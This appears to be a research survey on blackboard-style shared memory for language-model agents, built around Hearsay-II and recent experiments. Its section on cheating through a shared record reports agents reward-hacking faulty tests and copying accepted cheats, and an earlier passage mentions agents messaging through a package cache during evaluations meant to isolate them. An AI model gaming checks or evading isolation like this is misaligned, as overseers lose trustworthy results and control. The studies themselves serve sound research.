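| ARIADNE with depth-first search | 40.0% |
| ARIADNE taking the best next step, without backtracking | 36.4% |
| CodeSim | 26.1% |

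Removing the tree search eliminates about half of ARIADNE's lead over CodeSim, which supports the old finding that control matters. The other half could come from the blackboard, the agents' instructions, the generated tests or the additional tokens. Every version tested kept the blackboard, so the experiment does not measure its contribution.

### Checking what agents write

PatchBoard, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), has the closest equivalent to Hearsay-II's triggers. First, a model called the Architect designs a shared structure of named fields for the task and specifies which fields each agent may read and change. When an agent proposes a change to some fields, an ordinary program called the kernel tests it on a copy and accepts it only if the format is valid, the agent has permission and the result obeys the rules. An accepted change can trigger other agents, such as a verifier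 when an unverified claim is added.

Zhang and colleagues tested the systems on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. In 630 runs per system, PatchBoard completed 84.6 percent of the tasks. Flock, an existing framework that its makers describe as a blackboard, completed 61.6 percent, and LangGraph, which arranges agents in a graph, completed 30.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues report 45,500 tokens per completed task for PatchBoard and 64,200 for Flock. Multiplied by the success rates, these figures come to about 38,500 and 39,500 tokens per attempt, so PatchBoard's lead over Flock did not come from using more tokens. It may partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues set up Flock, with only a planner and an executor.

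They also tried two simpler blackboards, one of plain text and one with a fixed format but no kernel, and both completed fewer tasks than PatchBoard. Removing the checked changes or the limits on what each agent reads caused the largest losses. The smallest reading limit they tried, 1,000 characters, worked best. In Hearsay-II, levels limited what each knowledge source had to read. Han and Zhang's agents read everything on the blackboard, so only the cleaner limits how much they read.

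The kernel checks a change's form but not its truth. When Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each kind, PatchBoard rejected every change that broke the format or that an agent had no permission to make. It still accepted 43 percent of the false claims, compared with 70 percent for the plain blackboard and 66 percent for the formatted one. On HotpotQA, a test of answering questions from evidence, PatchBoard was about as accurate as the other systems, and Flock made the fewest unsupported claims.

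### What the new designs keep

This table compares the four systems on the parts that defined Hearsay-II.

| Part | Han and Zhang | Salemi and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | messages in prose | requests for help | constraints, strategies, tests, repairs | named fields |
| Levels | none | none | four sections, not levels | fields designed for each task |
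| Rival hypotheses | agents discuss them away | none | competing strategies and drafts | no special place for them |
| Ratings | none | none | strategy weights, average rewards | a status, such as verified |
| Triggers | none | every helper reads every request | none | rules that react to accepted changes |
| Choice of next step | a language model | main agent posts, helpers volunteer | tree search | a queue of triggered agents |
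| Different expertise | instructions, two base models | different files | instructions, plus results of running code | instructions and permissions |

None of these systems has linked levels like Hearsay-II's. ARIADNE comes closest to Hearsay-II's handling of uncertainty, because it keeps competing candidates and updates their ratings when evidence arrives. Its evidence is also unusually good, because running a program on a test input gives a result that no language model has to judge. That result serves the same purpose as the recorded sound in Hearsay-II.

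Other systems use the name more loosely. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes a program that improves the design of 3D-printed parts. Its agents read and write a shared object "in a fixed phase order", except that one agent can make the program skip later phases. Like the Hubble software, the program is a pipeline with a shared store.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents DeLM, which has no controller. Its agents take work from a queue, look at what others are doing, and add findings or corrections to a shared record. The paper criticises Han and Zhang's system and the data-finding system for relying on a control agent and using the board mainly as a message channel. The second criticism is fair to the data-finding system but less so to Han and Zhang's, whose agents read the accumulated record in every round. Removing the controller brings back the question Rice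 raised with Poligon of how such a system ensures that its most useful knowledge runs first.

### The board or the extra computing

A group of agents can do better than one agent just by making more attempts. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. The group still has to choose the right attempt, and a majority vote often helps. To show that a blackboard is useful, an experiment has to compare it with independent agents that use the same amount of computing.

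Han and Zhang included a majority vote as a baseline, and it averaged 60.6 percent. Its scores on the mathematics tests, 36.0 and 39.8 percent, are close to those of the models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so it apparently combined answers produced without such reasoning. A vote over several step-by-step answers would have been a much stronger baseline. They compared token use with other multi-agent systems but not with a single model.

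The advantage of groups over single agents has usually shrunk when the two were given fairer budgets. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require several steps. Single agents matched or beat groups that had the same number of reasoning tokens. The paper relates this to the theorem in information theory that a message computed from some evidence cannot contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. If one agent can read all the evidence, passing summaries between agents can lose information but not add any, although a second agent may still catch a mistake.

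Studies also differ in how they count tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents, and enforces a ceiling on each run, whereas an earlier study matched budgets only on average. Even the stricter count leaves out what the agents read, which favours blackboards. On the MATH test, input made up 78 percent of the tokens in Han and Zhang's system.

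The most informative comparison so far is *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026). It compares each group with as many independent copies of the same model as could run on the number of tokens the group writes. Its strictest baseline is the chance that at least one copy is right. No method of choosing among independent answers could beat that baseline, so a group that does must have produced some correct answers through interaction.

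A blackboard shared by four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, all of which could see the whole question, scored 90.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond. It used about four times as many tokens as one copy and did not reliably beat it. In tests with a smaller model, neither debate nor DeLM beat a majority vote that used the same number of tokens on any of six benchmarks. A blackboard beat the vote on four of them when a larger model reviewed the answers and picked one, but the larger model's better judgment could explain that gain.

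Results differed when each agent held only some of the facts. HiddenBench is a set of 65 decisions in which the facts that all the agents share point to the wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when they pool their private facts. He and colleagues tried several ways of communicating:

| Method | Correct decisions | Tokens, in independent agents | Chance that one of those agents is right |
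|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard with free messages | 36.9% | 8.6 | 70.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 68.8% | 8.8 | 70.3% |
| Shared record with everyone's facts attached | 88.1% | 7.9 | 69.1% |
| Passing on private facts only | 95.9% | 6.2 | 64.9% |

A single agent with all the facts and an equal budget scored 94.2 percent. The blackboard did badly because its messages were mostly conclusions drawn from partial facts, and other agents adopted them. When the agents passed on the facts instead, they used fewer tokens and did slightly better than the fully informed agent.

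This blackboard had no control component, levels or ratings, so the result is not evidence against Hearsay-II's design. But it makes Hearsay-II's links look more important, because another knowledge source could follow them back to the evidence and reach a different conclusion. A prose message can omit all its evidence, and the messages in these tests often did.

The data-finding system most resembles HiddenBench, because each file agent knows about files that the others have not seen. Communication could therefore plausibly help there, and the helpers return file locations, loading instructions and samples of the data instead of only their conclusions. No one has tested whether posting the request adds anything once the main agent can reach every helper with the same budget.

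## How language-model agents use a store they share

Besides boards designed for sharing, like the ones in those systems, agents also share storage that nobody designed for communication, such as caches and scratch folders. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how builders moved from separate memories connected by messages to shared stores. The shared stores became cluttered, agents writing at the same time interfered with each other, and there was no control over who could read what.

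### Two halves of one calculation

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents use one another's notes when nobody has told them that other agents exist. They started from an incident in July 2026, when agents used a shared package cache to post messages to one another during evaluations in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

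In each run, four copies of one model each receive a short arithmetic task and a store that the instructions describe as attached to the agent's own workspace. An agent has at most 20 steps, and at each step it can list the entry names, read an entry, write an entry, or submit its answer. Entries are not labeled with their author.

Two of the four agents each need a number that the other computes. In one run, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and agent 2 the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to submit the product, 1,326. All four agents listed the store at the start and found it empty. Agents 0 and 2 then wrote their sums to the store under the names given in their tasks, "C_B" and "C_A". They listed the store again, read each other's sums, and both submitted 1,326 at step 5.

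The other two agents could finish their tasks alone. Both happened to save a result as "eighth_term", so the second save overwrote the first. The agent that saved first read back 77, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own answer of 52.

Across nine models, the share of runs in which some agent read another's entry ranged from all to none. It happened in all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, 26 of 49 with GPT-5.4 mini, 2 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the difference came from how often agents wrote entries. The two agents that needed each other's information rarely wrote anything down in Claude Sonnet 5's runs, and never did in Gemini 3.7 Flash's. In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing displayed another agent's entry, a read followed. When the experimenters put both halves of the information into the store beforehand, all four models tested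 this way, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, found and used them almost every time.

A second researcher rebuilt the test program from a written description, without seeing the original code or results. The pattern held for most models, but GPT-5.4 mini's rate was 28 points lower, and GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs because the program rejected the format of its replies. With the researcher's own wording of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's agents still read others' entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents got the right answer in only 13.

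The original team had seen some early figures from the rebuilt version before it produced most of its own data for this comparison. The follow-up experiments avoid that weakness because both sides fixed the design in advance and exchanged digital fingerprints of their results before looking at each other's. The follow-up varied whether the four agents really shared the store and whether the instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, with 50 runs per row in each version. Each cell lists the original program's result first, then the rebuilt one's.

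| Store | "Check again" clause | One of the pair wrote an entry | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair got the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | included | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared | left out | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | included | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | left out | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The design nearly guarantees the fall to zero with a private store, because neither agent could calculate the other's half. But the result confirms that the agents had no other way to get the answer.

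Agents wrote to the store about as often when nobody else could read it as when everybody could. They could not tell which kind of store they had, so this looks like note-taking, with no sign that they wrote for a reader. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had needed a partner's half and had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another worker or process, and none of these ran on GPT-6 Astra.

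Some apparent sharing was accidental. With the second researcher's wording, GPT-5 nano's agents read others' entries in 17 of 50 runs without listing the store. Most of these agents had saved a result under a generic name such as "calc", then read that entry after another agent had overwritten it. None of the 50 runs ended with both agents right.

### Triggering and remembering to look

Every agent in the shared runs looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. The partner's first entry usually appeared one step later, so an agent had to look again to see it. Without the clause, no GPT-6 Astra agent looked again after the partner wrote. With it, 99 of 100 did in the original program and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one.

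In Hearsay-II, the blackboard monitor triggered each condition program when a relevant change occurred, so no program had to remember to check the blackboard. The programs in the Hubble pipeline checked for work themselves, but their code made them do so continually. In the scratch-store experiment, half a sentence of ordinary workplace advice prompted the agents to check, and it worked less well on other models. In the original program, this advice raised the number of runs in which GPT-5.4 mini used others' entries from 11 to 33 of 50. The rebuilt program showed no clear effect, though it had lost many of that model's runs to rejected replies.

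Builders could add triggers to a store like this one. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that change shared files and databases, argues that the surrounding software must either make an agent re-read what has changed or notify it of the change, because otherwise the agent may act on outdated information.

However, triggers alone would have helped few of the agents that lacked the clause. In the original program, the partner had written something for only 29 of the 100, and 16 of those 29 had already submitted their answers, so a trigger could have reached only the other 13. Hearsay-II avoided both problems because its action programs wrote their results on the blackboard as part of their normal operation, and the system as a whole decided when to stop. A language-model blackboard would need rules for when agents write results and when they stop.

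*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways of giving an agent stored information. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each customer-service task twice, and a store recorded the last few actions of any failed first attempt. One version put a summary of those actions into the agent's instructions at the start. The other checked every action against the store and added a warning if the same action had come before a failure. With either version, agents succeeded on 54 percent of second attempts, the same rate as agents with no access to the store.

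The comparison could have detected only a large difference, because just 8 to 17 pairs of results were informative. It also doesn't test whether an agent remembers to check the shared store, since neither version left that to the agent.

Its most useful finding is how much results can vary by chance. The store was empty on the first attempts, so the versions should have performed alike. Yet the summary version beat the warning version by 18 percentage points in one set of 100 tasks and trailed it by 3 points in another. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that the gains reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were too small to distinguish from noise of this size, although the noise differs between models and tasks.

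### Cheating through a shared record

An agent that reads others' entries can also pick up their mistakes and bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with designs fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Under the instructions, an agent that could not finish honestly had to stop and explain why.

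Most of the experiments used a shared store, a file where every agent could read its teammates' submitted code. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because one test was wrong, the check accepted cheating submissions and rejected honest ones.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, usually after seeing just one. Among those that saw only honest work, 4 percent cheated.

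Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, a language model reviewed the submissions and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations: the "accepted" label works as permission, and the entry's working code gives agents a method.

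The second explanation matters for any blackboard that keeps failed attempts. Hearsay-II left rejected hypotheses on the board, but its knowledge sources used them only as their programmers had specified. A language model can learn from an entry regardless of its label, so a store that keeps discarded attempts for later use also presents them as examples.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. In an experiment with a team chat channel, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the record had no label for the cheat, compared with 82 percent after the same warning when the record already described it as accepted.

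Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' latest code without labels. With one planted cheater per network, 11 percent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent cheated in that later round.

The cheating did not always carry over to later problems. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

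These experiments made cheating unusually tempting because no honest program could pass. Most of them used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that cheating learned by one agent in training spreads to others that share its code and plans, even from small models to stronger ones. Vaid reports that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance may depend on the version and the task. Hu and colleagues also report that cheating can lead a system to assign more work to the agents that do it. This is a risk for any control component that favours sources with a good record, as Hearsay-II's scheduler did.

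Errors persist in a store even when only one agent uses it. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted false values in a single agent's memory during long dialogues. At the end, 80 percent of the false values remained, and 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the false record. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the memory held no other evidence on the question, but by only 10 when other records or images still supported the right answer. This is a reason to keep several independent pieces of evidence for a conclusion, as Hearsay-II's links allowed.

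### Errors passed in messages

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how errors grow in groups of agents that communicate by messages and have no shared store. They compared a single agent with four ways of organising a group across 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation, with equal computing budgets.

| Organisation | Who checks the agents' work | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
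|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody else | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | nobody; the system joins the outputs together | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | the agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | a coordinator, with some debate | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification figures estimate, from records of each run, how much extra work the agents' failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues measured amplification by failed tasks, it was only about 1.1 to 1.3. After they allowed for other factors, such as how efficiently each group worked, error amplification did not significantly predict how well a group performed.

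The independent agents never exchanged anything, so their high figure cannot come from errors passing between them. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the system combining the agents' outputs without checking them first. The results are therefore better evidence for checking work than for limiting communication. Kim and colleagues left out blackboards, saying that these assume structured messages, although Han and Zhang had already run one with messages in ordinary prose.

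Passing text from one agent to another can even remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three agents revise a text in turn and scored its unsupported or false claims after each agent. The score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, though factual consistency and quality also fell slightly. Unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, these were meant to improve the text they received.

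### Separating, naming and logging

Abrahamsson and colleagues advise builders to treat any storage that agents share as a communication channel. Each agent should have its own store unless sharing is intended. A shared store should have separate named areas and a log of who wrote each entry. Operators can also use the log to count how often agents read one another's work, provided they exclude agents reading back their own entries.

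*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes similar controls, covering who may read an entry, which version is current, where it came from and how it spreads. Vaid adds that a system should accept work only after the work passes tests the agents cannot see, and that honest agents may need a way to reverse an acceptance.

Giving each agent its own store would defeat the purpose of a blackboard. Any knowledge source in Hearsay-II could create a hypothesis or modify an existing one, and the system could assemble the traced sentence because two lines of work joined at the word "any". Partial separation may do no harm, though, since PatchBoard did worse without its limits on what each agent could read.

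Separate named areas would prevent accidents like the overwritten "eighth_term", but agents would have to know where to look. In the original scratch-store runs, 396 of 615 reads of another agent's entry used a name that appeared in the task itself. On a blackboard, the levels and labels could supply those shared names. If two agents wrote different values for the same quantity, the board could keep both as rival hypotheses.

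Logging who wrote each entry takes little computing, but it could weaken the anonymity that kept Hearsay-II's knowledge sources independent. A log that only the operators can read would preserve that anonymity. Showing the author to the agents would help them avoid counting their own evidence twice when another agent repeats it, but it could also change how they treat an entry. In one of Vaid's experiments, all 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

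## Should an agent's beliefs be kept on a blackboard?

Suppose a company's web server starts timing out one night, and a language-model agent has to find out why. It considers three causes: a failing disk, a memory leak in software that an engineer updated the previous evening, and a database that has run out of connections. Its best evidence is a system log full of disk errors, which began an hour before the update. Partway through, the agent notices that the log came from a different machine.

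The agent should now disregard the log, keep what it learned from other sources, and reassess the three causes. Whether it succeeds depends partly on what its beliefs consist of.

### Three senses of "belief"

People use the word "belief" for three different things in a language-model agent. The first is the model's tendency to give some answers before it sees any evidence, which comes from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Asked about a server that fails just after an update, the model will probably name the update as the cause. The second is the answer it reaches from its context, the text it is currently reading. If that text includes a log of disk errors, the model may name the disk instead. The third is an entry in a belief record, if the agent keeps one. Each entry states something the agent takes to be true, with the evidence and its degree of confidence, such as "failing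 disk, 90 percent, because of errors in the log".

Correcting a blackboard entry doesn't change the model or its context. If an engineer deletes the entry, the log that led to it is still in the context, and the model can reach the same conclusion again a minute later.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked each model for its position on a question, had it debate or read about the topic, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its positions on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes, since a good argument is a reason to change position.

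Geng and colleagues also set tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 percent of its stated positions but 40.0 percent of its actions. A record of only what an agent says it believes may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

The case for keeping an agent's beliefs on a blackboard rests on five premises:

1. Long tasks outrun what a model can keep track of in its context.
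2. Keeping rival explanations, with ratings, works better than committing to one.
3. What the agent writes down governs what it does.
4. The contributors to the board make independent errors.
5. A separate control component is worth its cost, even as models improve.

Premises 1 to 3 would justify a belief record for a single agent. Justifying a full blackboard, with several knowledge sources and a scheduler, also requires premises 4 and 5.

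### Long tasks outrun what a model tracks

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks with complete instructions and split each instruction into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per message. One task asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hears the target and the hourly rate first may answer "three hours", and has to give that up when it hears about the melting. (The right answer is five.)

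Splitting instructions over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39 percent across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. The models tended to answer too early and then rely too heavily on those answers. Splitting the instructions removed little information, because the models did 95 percent as well as on the originals when they received all the pieces as one list.

These conversations differ from the server fault, which has a definite cause whatever the user meant. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models do badly because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability. Training can also reduce the weakness. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to handle piecemeal instructions by imitating their own answers to complete ones,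 and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues report that even frontier models still did worse with piecemeal instructions in May 2026, but a designer who builds a blackboard only to fix this may find that a later model doesn't need one.

Problems caused by length are harder to fix through training. A long diagnosis can produce more text than fits in a model's context, and the surrounding software then has to compact the context by replacing older text with a summary. From then on the agent works from a written account of its beliefs, even if nobody designed one.

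Laban and colleagues' results suggest that such an account helps more if it replaces the history than if it sits on top of it. They tried restating all the pieces at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks were:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| The pieces, one per message | 59.1 |
| The pieces, one per message, then the full list | 76.6 |
| Only the full list, in a fresh conversation | 90.9 |

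In the last two rows the model ends up with the same list, but the conversation above the list differs, including the model's own premature answers. An agent that reads a perfect belief record after two hours of its own wrong guesses may have the same trouble.

Replacing the history also has drawbacks. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could act only from a written belief state. At each step, the model updated this text using its last action and the result, then chose its next action. The tasks were word, number and guessing games, plus a customer-service task in which the agent suggested checks to diagnose a faulty device or car, much like the server example.

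Agents that kept only a belief state succeeded less often than agents that kept the full history, by up to 58 percent for DeepSeek R1, 50 percent for DeepSeek V3 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some belief states left out information the agent needed later. Others contained bad deductions, such as assuming that a secret code could not repeat a digit, or memories of events that had never happened. The agents carried these mistakes forward because they no longer had the evidence that would have exposed them. Training helped here too. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded models for the accuracy of the belief state itself, the gap shrank from 21 to 8 percent in a collaborative coding task and disappeared in a number game.

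A more recent agent did no worse without its full history. The agent in Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) answers yes-or-no questions about future events. At each step, it writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. It scored 75.1 when it kept only its latest belief state and step, and 72.7 when it kept everything, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" scores 50. With only 92 complete pairs of results, the difference could be chance.

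The risk for the server agent is a summary like "log shows disk errors" that leaves out the machine's name. Once the original log is gone from the context, the agent cannot discover the mistake from anything it reads. A belief record therefore needs a link to the original log, just as Hearsay-II linked its hypotheses to their supports.

### Rated rivals beat a single account

Ratings help only if they are informative. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They stated 90 to 100 percent confidence, but the same model working alone answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly. If the server agent were as overconfident, an engineer would learn very little from a rating of 95 for the disk.

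Murphy's results are more encouraging. On 400 historical questions, the forecasting agent did significantly better than a baseline made from market prices and past frequencies. That version averaged several runs and adjusted the results statistically, so this does not show that a model's first stated probability is reliable. Murphy also tried having the model estimate how strongly each finding bore on the question, then having a program combine the estimates by Bayes' theorem. This was less accurate than letting the model state a new probability.

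Models have more trouble when someone withdraws evidence. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and also the highest score, so B is the right answer. Then the user withdraws B's priority. B is still right, because of the score, but many models switched to someone else. This table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

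| Task | Before the withdrawal | After, when the answer should stand | After, when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| Choosing a candidate, with brief reasoning first | 100.0 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |
| Tracking changes in a story (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |

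Except on the stories, the models were worse at keeping an answer that was still justified than at giving up one that wasn't. When a reason was withdrawn, they often treated the conclusion as withdrawn too. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points on cases where the answer should stand. Training on one kind of task helped a lot with that kind but only modestly with others. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

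In the server example, suppose the agent has kept plain notes: "Log full of disk errors, disk failing. Not the update. Writes to disk very slow. Memory use climbing since the update." Then it adds: "Ignore the log, wrong machine." A model reading these notes may drop the disk explanation altogether, as the models did with candidate B, although the slow writes still support it. It may also keep ruling out the update, because the note "Not the update" doesn't record that this conclusion came from the log.

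A blackboard that records reasons would store each finding with its effect on each possible cause. *CauProphet* (2026) describes an agent that compares rival causal explanations and gives a finding 0.5, 1 or 2 points for low, medium or high confidence. The points below are made up, but they use these weights.

| Finding | Failing disk | Memory leak | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log: disk errors | +2 | 0 | 0 |
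| Log: errors began before the update | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Slow writes, measured on the server | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory use climbing since the update | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Database close to its connection limit | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Total with the log** | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total without the log** | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the agent marks the log as withdrawn, an ordinary program can remove both of its rows and add up the rest. The disk stays in first place with a smaller lead, and the memory leak moves from last to second, so the next test should distinguish between the disk and the leak. Murphy's experience with Bayes' theorem suggests that such totals may be less accurate than the model's own judgement, but the program can undo a finding exactly, without relying on the model to react correctly.

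The model still has to notice the wrong machine name, and it has to have recorded that "errors began before the update" came from the log. Truth maintenance systems likewise depended on complete reports.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a working registry of this sort, built for an agent that investigates why materials form particular crystal structures. Each hypothesis has a probability, which can change only when the agent attaches evidence. For results from computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was sound. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. Requiring the machine's name in the certification would probably have exposed the wrong log.

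In one run the agent kept sixteen hypotheses and settled them all. Across the tasks, its ratings moved both up and down. It first rated one idea 0.45 and later supported it at 0.83, and it first rated a textbook explanation 0.50 and later refuted it at 0.14. However, it never overturned a hypothesis it had first rated above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high ratings for good ideas, or may not have tested those ideas hard enough. They did not measure whether the registry improved its answers, so the evidence for this premise is much stronger on revising beliefs than on the value of keeping many rival hypotheses.

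### What is written governs what the agent does

Hearsay-II's knowledge sources were programmed to act on the contents of the blackboard. A language model receives a belief record as text alongside other text, and may act on something else instead.

Murphy tested the effect of a written belief state by removing it, while leaving the agent the same tools and its full history.

| Model | Score without the belief state | Change with it |
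|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

Murphy does not know why GPT-5.4 gained nothing. One clue is that using the belief state made repeated runs on the same market question agree much more closely for the two Gemini models, but not for GPT-5.4. The belief state may make an inconsistent model's answers more consistent, which would leave less to gain for a model whose answers are already consistent.

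An agent may retrieve the right entry and still not use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 92 percent correctly when both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lived, and the question asked directly whether the old fact still held. It answered 30 percent correctly when the question took the old fact for granted, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride.

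Someone on the next shift might ask the server agent which replacement disk to order. The question assumes that the disk is at fault, and the agent may simply recommend one, even if it would have answered "we withdrew that log" when asked directly whether the disk was at fault.

Adding a memory system often did not help. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing systems they tried. When a question mentioned the old fact, LightMem's search found the new evidence 77.5 percent of the time but usually ranked the old evidence first. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often had the outdated entry available but classified only 3.3 percent of such entries as needing an update.

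*StaleBench* (2026) describes the same failure in a simpler case. Given two stored statements that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for different teams, a similarity search returned the outdated one 53 percent of the time, about as often as random choice would. Graphiti, a memory tool already in use, marks outdated facts as invalid when it stores new ones, but its default search ignores the marks.

Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMEM, decides which entries are out of date when new evidence is written to memory. A model compares each new piece of evidence with the old entries it might affect and marks them as active, stale or unresolved. When a question arrives, the software uses stale entries only as history and blocks any premise that depends on them. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, and to at least 75 percent on questions that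 took the old fact for granted. The score was only 32 to 43 percent on requests that mentioned neither fact but depended on the new one, such as a plan for this week's commute. The software was better at keeping wrong beliefs out of answers than at getting the model to apply the right ones.

In the server case, labelling the log "withdrawn" is therefore not enough. Vaid's agents, too, often copied cheats that the shared record had labelled as rejected. The program that prepares the model's context should leave the log's two findings out of the current evidence and keep them in an archive that the agent can open if it chooses to.

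Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared their registry with an agent that only made and revised plans. That agent spent 83 percent of its research steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates, but it had no tool for recording a belief, and there were only three runs of each agent. They also cite a larger analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, in which agents ignored evidence in about two-thirds of their runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only about a quarter.

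### Contributors err independently

If three agents investigate the server and all report a failing disk, their agreement is strong evidence only if they could have made mistakes independently. Agents that run on the same model and read the same log may all make the same mistake, such as missing a machine name.

Begin and colleagues put a number on this. If *N* agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

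*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. The copies of one model in their markets had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. As *N* grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no number of copies would be worth more than about 1.4 either. In their tests the accuracy of the market stayed flat from 5 agents to 40, and was no better than that of one agent working alone.

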